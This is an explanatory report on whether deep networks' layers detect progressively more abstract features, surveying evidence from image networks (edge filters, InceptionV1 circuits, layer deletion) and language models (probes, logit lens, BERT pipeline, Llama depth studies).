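# Layers as feature detectors in deep learning, and whether training is trial and error

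## What are layers, features and training?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The programs are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values. They transcribe speech, recognise faces, translate between languages and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A review of the field by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) puts the number of these values in a typical system at hundreds of millions. Cotra's primer *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021) puts it at hundreds of billions for the largest networks of that year.

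Nobody chooses so many values one by one, and a list of them explains very little. Explanations for the public therefore tend to rely on two simple descriptions.

In the layered-detector picture, each stage of a network detects more abstract things than the one before. For an image, the early stages detect edges, later ones detect parts such as an eye or a beak, and the last ones detect whole objects. The network's answer depends on what the last stages detect.

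In the trial-and-error picture of training, the computer guesses a change to the network's adjustable values, keeps it if the answers improve, drops it if they get worse, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

This report uses theory and experiment to test how much of each picture is correct. The layered picture has a respectable source in LeCun and his co-authors, who wrote that the first layer "typically" represents edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and the third "may" assemble these into parts of familiar objects. The website of StarTalk, a popular science show, describes three layers that detect an edge, then a beak, then a bird's head.

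### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron, or unit, is a small calculation. It multiplies each input number by a separate weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The bias usually counts as a weight too. The output is the neuron's activation. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

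A layer is a set of neurons that take their inputs from the same place, normally the activations of the previous layer. The first layer takes the raw input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. In a small network that Cotra draws, three input numbers feed two neurons, whose activations feed two more, which makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 weights, not counting biases. A "deep" network is one with many layers.

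A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a beak or a vertical edge at a certain spot. A feature detector is a neuron whose activation is high when the feature is present. A detector can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many activations, because a network may spread one feature over many neurons.

### A detector built from detectors

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 2015 review, explains layers by designing a bird detector. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview with Mounk, he starts with a neuron connected to six pixels, three on the left with large positive weights and three on the right with large negative ones. The neuron detects an edge by turning on when the left side is brighter than the right. Further layers combine edges into a possible beak (two rows of edges meeting at a point) or a possible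 eye (six edges in a ring), and then combine a suitably placed beak and eye into a possible head. Hinton says that this is what a person would build by hand, and that it is the target for learning.

The arithmetic can be shown with a smaller design, a neuron whose input is an image patch three pixels wide and three high, with 0 for a dark pixel and 1 for a bright one. The neuron has nine weights, one per pixel, in three identical rows of (−1, 0, 1). A grid of weights like this is called a filter, and this one is labelled V. On a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), dark on the left and bright on the right, each row contributes 1 and the total is 3. On a uniformly bright patch, the −1 and the 1 in each row cancel, so the total is 0. V therefore detects vertical edges. Turning the grid on its side, so that its rows are (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), gives a filter H that detects horizontal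 edges.

Now add a neuron in a second layer that computes ReLU(V + H − 3).

| Patch (rows from top to bottom) | V | H | ReLU(V + H − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 1,1,1 / 1,1,1 / 1,1,1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge: 0,0,1 / 0,0,1 / 0,0,1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge: 0,0,0 / 0,0,0 / 1,1,1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corner: 0,0,0 / 0,1,1 / 0,1,1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diagonal: 0,0,0 / 0,0,1 / 0,1,1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

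A pure vertical or horizontal edge scores 3, which the constant −3 reduces to 0. At the corner, each filter gives only 2, but together they pass the threshold. The second-layer neuron's only inputs are the amounts of vertical and horizontal edge, so it has no direct connection to the pixels. Its weights define a corner in terms of those amounts, which makes it a detector built from detectors.

The last row of the table shows that a filter's name can be misleading. Both filters give the centre pixel a weight of zero, so darkening that pixel doesn't change their output, and the "corner detector" responds just as strongly to something closer to a diagonal. Hinton makes the same point about beaks, since the corner of a table seen at an angle also has a beak's shape.

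The example also doesn't need two layers. V + H amounts to a single filter with rows (−2, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), so one neuron connected directly to the pixels could do the same job on these patches. A task that does need two layers is detecting a vertical edge whichever side is bright, while giving 0 on an even grey. A single ReLU neuron can't do this, because the pixel-by-pixel average of an edge and its photographic negative is an even grey. The neuron's total on the grey is therefore the average of its totals on the two edges, so if both of those are positive, the grey's total is positive too. With two layers, one first-layer neuron computes ReLU(V), another computes ReLU(−V), and a second-layer neuron adds them, giving 3 on the edge, 3 on its negative and 0 on the grey.

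Cases like this are common in real image recognition. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may differ greatly pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may look nearly identical. A network has to ignore the large difference and respond to the small one, which a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold cannot do.

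### Convolution, transformers and the residual stream

An edge can appear anywhere in an image, so V is useful everywhere. Convolution applies the same filter at every position. In a five-by-five image, V fits in three positions across and three down. If every row of the image is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), the results form a three-by-three grid in which every row is (0, 3, 3). This grid is called a feature map, and it shows where the feature is and how strongly it is present. A convolutional network stacks convolutional layers, usually with many filters in each.

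The transformer is the design behind large language models, and Yuille and Kersten (2026) report in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* that it has increasingly replaced convolutional networks in vision as well. It divides its input into pieces (roughly, words or parts of words in a text, or small squares in an image) and holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece. An operation called attention then combines information from pieces that may be far apart. Which pieces matter to which depends on the input, whereas a neuron in a convolutional layer has a fixed neighbourhood of inputs.

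Each layer of a transformer computes a change to these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds can remain in this total, where a much later layer can use it directly. So although the layers run in a fixed order, a late layer need not build on the one just before it.

### Where the layered idea came from

The idea of stacking detectors on detectors came from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 single cells in the brains of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 as "simple". Light in some regions of a simple cell's visual field raised its rate of firing and light in neighbouring regions suppressed it, so lighting the whole area evenly had little or no effect.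 Some of these cells had just two regions, side by side, and responded best to an edge lying exactly along the boundary between them, much as V does.

The other 70 cells were "complex". They also preferred a bar or an edge at a particular angle, but its exact position mattered much less. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell takes its input from a group of simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions, so an edge anywhere in the area will excite at least one of them. They had no direct evidence for this wiring and called the scheme "obviously tentative". The step from simple to complex cells adds tolerance to position, but the 1962 scheme did not extend to detecting beaks or faces.

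Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, hypothesized the higher stages and simulated the whole network on a computer. The network alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". Each S-cell detects a particular local pattern, and each C-cell responds if any of a small cluster of S-cells that detect the same pattern responds, which gives the network some tolerance to shifts. In Fukushima's example, the letter A, cells in the first stage detect the peak and the two junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. A cell in the next stage responds only when all three are present in roughly the right arrangement and features that do not belong, such as stray line ends, are absent.

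The neocognitron learned without labels. After each image, the program strengthened the inputs of the S-cells that had responded most strongly in their neighbourhood, and did the same for their copies at other positions. Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, in varying positions. By the end, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared. The network also learned all ten digits, but this was harder and required carefully adjusted settings and a skilful order of presentation.

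Fukushima knew that some nerve fibres reach complex cells without passing through simple ones, and he conceded that the hierarchy of Hubel and Wiesel "does not hold in its original form". He kept it as a description of the main flow of information. Neuroscientists still describe the visual system in broadly this way. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species* (2022) summarises the order as simple edges in the primary visual cortex, shapes and textures in a later area, and specific objects later still.

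### Training

Most deep learning compares the network's output with a correct answer, which Fukushima's procedure never did. The correct answer may be a label that a person has attached to an image or, for a language model, the next word of the text. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and training is the search for weights that make the loss small.

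The usual training method is gradient descent. The weights start out random. For each weight, the computer calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount. The full list of these figures is the gradient, and a procedure called backpropagation computes them all at once. The computer then changes all the weights slightly, in the combination that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the calculation with the new weights. LeCun and colleagues compare the loss to a hilly landscape, with each step going down the steepest slope. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses only a small sample of the examples and so gives a noisy estimate of the gradient.

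The goal of training is a network that generalises, meaning it performs well on examples it was not trained on. Researchers measure this on a separate test set, because a network could in principle reach a low loss on the training examples by memorising them.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) combined these ideas in a network for reading postcodes, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. (Le Cun is the Yann LeCun of the 2015 review.) They took digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and added some printed ones. As they acknowledged, their design resembled the neocognitron, with layers of feature maps alternating with layers that averaged neighbouring values and so blurred the exact positions, but backpropagation set the weights. After 30 passes through 9,840 training images, which together with testing took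 about three days on a workstation of the time, the network misread 1.1% of the training images and 3.4% of 2,707 test images. It generalised well, and the test was fairly hard, since about half of the errors came from digits that an earlier program had cut out of the envelope badly.

Some of this layered structure comes from the network's design rather than from training. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a network with every possible connection would have far too many free weights to generalise, so they built in what they already knew about recognising shapes. They connected each neuron in the first layer to a window of five by five pixels and made all 576 neurons in a feature map share the same 26 weights. The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent values to learn. The area of the image that a neuron draws on also widens from layer to layer, whatever the weights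 are. In the second layer of feature maps, it is 14 pixels across. The move from small patterns to large ones was therefore part of the design, and training determined which patterns the neurons would respond to.

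## What do the layers of an image network detect?

Each weight in the first layer of a trained image network applies to a pixel, so the layer's filters can be viewed as small pictures. Most show edges at various angles or blobs of contrasting colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) notes that these patterns are so common in networks trained on photographs that researchers who find anything else suspect bad settings or a software bug.

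Deeper layers are harder to interpret. A weight in the fifth layer multiplies the activation of a neuron in the fourth, so its value reveals little unless we already know what that neuron detects. Researchers therefore usually start by finding images that activate a neuron, then work out what in those images it responds to.

### From activations back to pixels

The simplest way to find out what a neuron detects is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. The usual collection is ImageNet, whose 2012 competition version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. This method may not separate things that often occur together in photographs. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, the neuron may detect dogs or grass.

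Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, narrowed this down with a procedure that runs the network backwards from a single activation. Their network used max pooling, which takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map and discards the rest. As an image passes through, the program records where each largest value was. It then keeps the activation under study, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and works down towards the pixels, repeating these steps at each layer:

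1. Unpool: put each value back in its recorded position and leave zeros around it.
2. Rectify: replace any negative values with zero.
3. Filter: multiply the filter that produced each value by that value, and add the resulting patches together in the layer below.

The vertical-edge filter V has three rows of (−1, 0, 1), so an activation of 3 becomes a patch with three rows of (−3, 0, 3). The patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, and it lies where the edge was. Because the recorded positions come from one photograph, the final result looks like a fragment of that photograph, with the parts that contributed most standing out.

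Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet and applied the procedure to the nine strongest activations of randomly chosen feature maps, using photographs from outside the training set. Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Those in the fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a range of poses. But the nine photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature map had little in common, and the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

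They checked the reconstructions by moving a grey square across photographs. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the strongest fifth-layer feature map seemed to respond to the dog's face, and covering the face reduced both the map's activity and the probability that the network gave to "Pomeranian". With the face hidden and a ball still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel.

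They also tested whether the network detects parts of objects. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently the masking raised or lowered the activations in a layer. Lower scores mean more consistency. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed masks, so hiding an eye had a similar effect on different dogs. In the seventh layer, the scores for all the masks were almost equal, between 0.068 and 0.073, perhaps because the top layers were distinguishing breeds. Five dogs are a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that a network can form part detectors even when its training labels name only whole objects.

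### Feature visualisation

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method that starts with an image of random noise, rather than a photograph, and changes it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

For example, V's total is 0 for an even grey patch, in which every pixel is 0.5. Raising a pixel in the right-hand column raises the total, raising one in the left-hand column lowers it, and the middle column has no effect. Changing each pixel in the outer columns by 0.1 in the direction that raises the total makes every row (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and the total 0.6. After five such steps, every row is (0, 0.5, 1) and the total is 3. The patch now shows an edge, with the middle column still grey because it doesn't affect the total. For a neuron many layers up, backpropagation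 calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's output.

This simple version of the method fails on a deep neuron, producing an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron but never occur in photographs. The method therefore needs constraints. One penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third uses a separate model that has learned what photographs look like, which gives the most realistic images but makes it unclear how much of the picture came from the network under study.

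A single generated image can also mislead. For one neuron in the middle of the network, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, penalising them for resembling each other. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur. The photographs that excited the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The two methods work best together, since the generated images show what can cause a response and the photographs show what usually does. Other researchers have questioned how well such pictures help people predict a neuron's behaviour.

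### The layers of InceptionV1

Researchers have studied InceptionV1 most closely in this way. Google researchers introduced this network, also called GoogLeNet, in 2014. A group led by Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, sorted all 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families by hand, counting copies of a filter at different positions as one neuron. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives examples from every layer from the fourth, mixed3a, to the last, mixed5b.

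Together, the survey and the appendix cover the whole network:

| Layer | Examples of what its neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges, contrasts between colours |
| conv2d1 | Edges with either side bright, colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, crude small heads |
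| mixed4a | Dog eyes, bookshelves, text |
| mixed4b | Billiard balls, trees, architecture |
| mixed4c | Wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leads |
| mixed4d | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| mixed4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| mixed5a | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | Mostly collages with no clear subject |

The first layer is the most uniform. According to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's newsletter summary of the survey, 85% of its filters detect either lines or contrasting colours. The edge filters nearly always come in pairs, with one filter's weights the negative of the other's. Some neurons in the second layer add a pair's outputs together, so they respond to an edge whichever side is bright. They also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position, much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. In the third layer, about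 a quarter of the neurons detect lines.

The fourth and fifth layers contain families of detectors that few people would have included in a hand-made design. The large weights of a black-and-white detector in mixed3a are almost all negative and connect it to colour detectors, so any colour in the image suppresses it. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggest that these help to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, and boundary detectors in the next layer do use them. By mixed3b there are more than a dozen families. Some may be grouped only for convenience, since according to the survey its taxonomy could be useful to people but "ultimately somewhat arbitrary".

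### Two circuits

Pictures of what excites each neuron can show a sequence of features, but not whether later detectors use the earlier ones. Olah and his co-authors examined the weights to find out. They call a group of features and the weights between them a circuit.

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier layers. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. When both detect the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later detector therefore responds when the early one detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative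 weights along the same curve.

A simplified curve detector has a weight of 1 at each of five positions along the curve and a bias of −3. A complete curve activates the early detector at all five positions, so the output is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2. A straight line that touches the curve's path at two positions gives an output of ReLU(2 − 3) = 0.

Olah and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Artificial curves excited the neurons at the expected orientations, while straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one curve detector, its activation faded and the detector for the next orientation became active. In the most demanding test, reported in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand. The responses approximated those of the trained neurons across a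 range of curve sizes and orientations. This is good evidence that the account has the main mechanism right, though the trained circuit also has many small weights whose purpose is unknown.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found gaps in the orientations covered by the curve neurons, which Olah and colleagues had reported cover every orientation. Gorton then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that no single neuron represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Some of these items were curve detectors at the missing orientations. The autoencoder also took a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations and largely separated it into one feature for each. These results support the idea that layers contain detectors made of several neurons,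 but Gorton presents them as selected examples from early work, so they don't establish how many features the neuron-by-neuron survey missed.

The car circuit is closer to the popular account of parts and objects. A neuron in mixed4c responds to cars, and its inputs include detectors for wheels and car windows. It is excited by wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and by windows at the top. Hinton's hand-designed bird detector similarly checks the positions of a beak and an eye as well as their presence.

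The next layer doesn't fit that account, because it has no car detector of its own. Instead, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which makes it harder to recognise than in the layer before. Olah and colleagues suggest that spreading the feature this way saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs because the two seldom appear together.

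### Which layers work for another task?

Yosinski and his co-authors instead measured how useful each layer's features are for a new task. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze their weights, added new upper layers with random weights, and trained those on B. If the copied features are general, the new network should do as well as one trained entirely on B, which classified 62.5% of test photographs correctly.

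Copying one or two layers had almost no effect on accuracy. Copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it further. This was partly because later features are more specific to the categories in A, but a control experiment revealed a second cause. Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from the B network, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on B again. Although the copied features had been trained on the same task, accuracy still fell when the cut came after layers three to six, and fell most after four and five. The researchers concluded that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and that retraining the upper layers alone could not restore this. This explained most of the loss in layers three to five. In layers six and seven, the main cause was that the features were specific to A.

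Copied layers worked much less well when the two tasks were less similar. A random division of the categories puts some cats and some dogs in both sets, so the researchers also separated 551 categories of man-made things from 449 natural ones. With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random division. Features from the distant task were still better than random weights. With three or more frozen random layers, the network performed close to chance, though training failed to converge in at least one of these cases and other settings might have helped.

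When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, the networks did 1.6% better on average than those trained only on B. Later layers were therefore a useful starting point, even where their frozen features didn't suit the new task.

These results support the view that features gradually change from general to specific across the layers. They are weaker evidence that features become more abstract, because a feature can be useful for many tasks without being simple. The control experiment is also evidence against treating each layer as a self-contained set of detectors, since some features worked well only with the layers they were trained with.

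### Layers that a network can do without

If every layer builds on the one before, removing a layer should ruin the output of all later layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* by deleting layers from two kinds of trained network. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, a conventional convolutional network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any single layer reduced its accuracy to chance.

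The other was a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks. Each block computes a change f(y) to its input y and outputs y + f(y), as in a transformer's residual stream. Deleting almost any one block made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few that shrink the feature maps had only a modest effect. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was still around 20%.

The algebra for two blocks helps explain this. If the input is y, the output is y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y)). Deleting the first block changes this to y + f₂(y), so the second block still receives y, which was part of its usual input. Veit and colleagues describe such a network as a collection of paths, each going through some blocks and skipping the others. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, and the shorter paths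 supply most of the gradient during training.

The researchers also swapped pairs of blocks in the trained network, and the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling instead of jumping to chance level. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which block 20 detects things made from the features of block 19, but it doesn't rule out a looser progression. They only swapped blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same dimensions, and left the shrinking blocks in place, so they never moved the last part of the network in front of the first. A network could still progress from edges to objects over its full length while many neighbouring blocks make small, partly interchangeable changes.

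InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but its layers also detect a mix of simple and complex features. Mixed3b has crude head detectors alongside neurons that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another. In mixed4e, near the end, some neurons distinguish animal species while others detect the textures of ice cream, bread and cauliflower. One neuron there responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, which are alike mainly in shape. The last layer is the hardest to interpret, although the popular account would put the clearest object detectors there. Features become more complex with depth on average, but a neuron's layer is a poor predictor of what it detects.

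All of these experiments used convolutional networks, whose design already imposes an order from small patterns to large ones. A vision transformer's design imposes this order less strongly, because attention can combine distant parts of an image from the first layer. Any such order in a vision transformer would therefore come more from training.

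## Do language models also move from simple to abstract, layer by layer?

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most models learn by predicting the next token. If these models also move from simple to abstract, early layers should detect simple properties, such as a word's part of speech, and later layers should detect meaning. We can view the filters in an image network's first layer as pictures, but we can't do the same with a language model. Researchers instead study a layer by training a second program to extract information from it, by converting its output into words, or by removing it and seeing what changes.

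### How to read a layer

To test whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, we can train a small classifier called a linear probe. We take sentences in which people have labelled every word, run them through the model, and record the layer's activations for each word. We then train a weighted sum of those activations to be positive for nouns and negative for verbs, keeping the model's own weights fixed. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

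A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A course chapter by Bau Lab adds that researchers have to choose the labels in advance, so a probe can only find what they thought to look for. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) describes two deeper doubts. The probe may have learned to do the task from its own training examples. And a network can't add information about a sentence that the sentence didn't already contain, so a probe's score may reflect how easy the information is to extract more than whether it is there.

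The logit lens, which an anonymous blogger introduced in 2020, needs no labels. A language model ends with a table of weights that turns the last vector in the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher score gets a higher probability. The logit lens applies the same table to the vector after an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there.

In a small example, the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The score for "the" is twice the first number, the score for "Paris" is twice the second, and the score for "Rome" equals the second.

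| Layer | Change it adds | Residual stream | "the" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The lens shows "the" scoring highest after layer 1 and "Paris" scoring highest from layer 2 onwards. But if the stream had a third number that the table did not use, a layer could store anything there for later layers to use, and the lens would not show it.

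A related problem in real models is that different layers may represent the same feature differently, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls representational drift. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, produced readable predictions from earlier layers.

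Removing a layer tests whether the output depends on it, which probes and lenses can't do. In a transformer, a researcher can remove a layer by passing the residual stream to the next layer unchanged. If the predictions get worse, they depended on the removed layer, but the test doesn't show what that layer computed. Some of the damage may also come from giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

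### A pipeline in BERT?

Older programs for analysing language often worked in stages. One stage labelled parts of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom, and which words referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for these stages in BERT, a Google transformer that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

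Tenney and his co-authors trained probes for eight tasks on the 24 layers of the larger version of BERT. For each task, the first probe used only the input vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding words. Each later probe added one more layer, starting with layer 1, so the rise in score measured what that layer contributed. The researchers then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the rise in score at that layer, to get an "expected layer" for the task. If a task gained 20 points at layer 1, 10 at layer 2 and 10 at layer 5, its expected layer would be (20 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 5) / 40 = 2.25.

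The tasks came out in roughly the traditional order, with parts of speech first, then grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Individual sentences often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", for example, a more abstract fact came first and helped to settle a simpler one. The early probes labelled Toronto as a place, but the label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team, after they had identified Toronto as the thing that someone "smoked".

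Many researchers accepted the pipeline, and a separate 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, placing surface information (such as sentence length) in BERT's bottom layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues re-examined both results and found the evidence inconclusive. In Jawahar's data, from the 12-layer version of BERT, scores peaked between layers 6 and 9 on all three grammar tasks and four of the five meaning tasks. On one of these tasks, detecting a verb's tense, the scores for layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3%.

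Niu, Lu and Penn also built a new probe and ran it with 20 random starting points. They compared each task's most relevant layer with its place in the pipeline using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.503 with all ten tasks but only 0.134 without the two surface tasks. The most relevant layer also varied between sentences and between random starts.

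Niu and colleagues object that the expected layer is an average, so it can hide where the gains occur. A task that gained half its points at layer 1 and half at layer 23 would have an expected layer of 12, where it gained nothing. In the data from Tenney's group, the largest gain for every task came in the first four layers, and the gains for tasks about meaning were spread over much of the network. Niu and colleagues argue that BERT could equally well carry all these kinds of information in parallel. Surface information seems easiest to extract from early layers, but the evidence that grammar comes before meaning is much weaker.

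### Up to meaning and back to words

The residual stream lets a late layer directly use what a much earlier one added. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for such links in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. Some layers directly affected much later ones.

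A transformer's design also requires its final vector to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The middle layers may represent a city, a mood or a step in an argument, but the last layers have to turn that into one particular next token, which may be only a piece of a word. We should therefore expect features to become more abstract at first and then more concrete again.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages that follow this course. They studied models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their account relies partly on specialised "prediction" neurons, which each raise the scores of a particular group of tokens, and "suppression" neurons, which lower them.

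| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Combine the tokens of a word or name | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering (to about halfway) | Build features of meaning from context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer |
| Prediction ensembling (second half) | Turn those features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and are most common about 85% of the way through |
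| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

For the first stage, they found an attention component in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that gathers information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word into its last token. For the third, they trained probes to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Probes using several prediction neurons together did better than probes using any single one, so many neurons seem to each contribute a little to the prediction.

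They also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining, and swapping did less harm than deleting. This resembles what Veit and colleagues found in residual image networks. The ends of the network were more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined them in Pythia, but did much less damage in GPT-2.

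The four stages are a hypothesis about what happens on average. Lad and his co-authors say that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that particular kinds of token may develop differently. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), for example, predictions of function words such as "the" settle in earlier layers than predictions of content words and recalled facts. Early layers tend to rank common words highest, before the model has combined much of the context.

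The rise and fall also appears when researchers use a language model's layers for other tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of each layer in several models as a summary of a text, and tested these summaries on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last layer, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. Luck wouldn't explain why the best layer was so often near the middle, although with so many layers, one might beat the last by luck. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task.

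They found a different pattern in four of the five vision transformers they tested, whose accuracy at classifying images rose steadily all the way to the final layers. The exception, AIM, did best in its middle layers. It learns by predicting the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, which suggests that the late decline comes from next-piece prediction and has little to do with text itself. BERT doesn't quite fit this explanation, since its middle layers also beat its last one even though it learns by filling in gaps instead of predicting what comes next. As with the copied layers in image networks, a layer's usefulness for other tasks is only weak evidence of abstraction.

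### Do later layers compute anything new?

Csordás and colleagues tested how much later layers in Llama 3.1 70B build on earlier results. They ran the model on ten school maths problems, skipped each layer in turn, and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers contributed, but skipping one in the second half changed it much less. The researchers then skipped layers only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Yet the late layers mattered as much as the others for predicting the current token. Csordás and his co-authors concluded that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and computes few results that other layers reuse. The logit lens predictions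 supported this, since they began to approach the final ones at about the same depth.

They also looked for signs that a model solves a problem in steps, with each step in a later layer than the one before. If it did this for a sum such as 5 + 7 − 3, the 3 should still affect the answer in layers where the 5 no longer does. They tested this kind of prediction on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's vector at a given layer with an uninformative average. On a basic arithmetic question, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that. On larger sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B didn't rely more on its later layers when the maths was harder or the question needed more facts.

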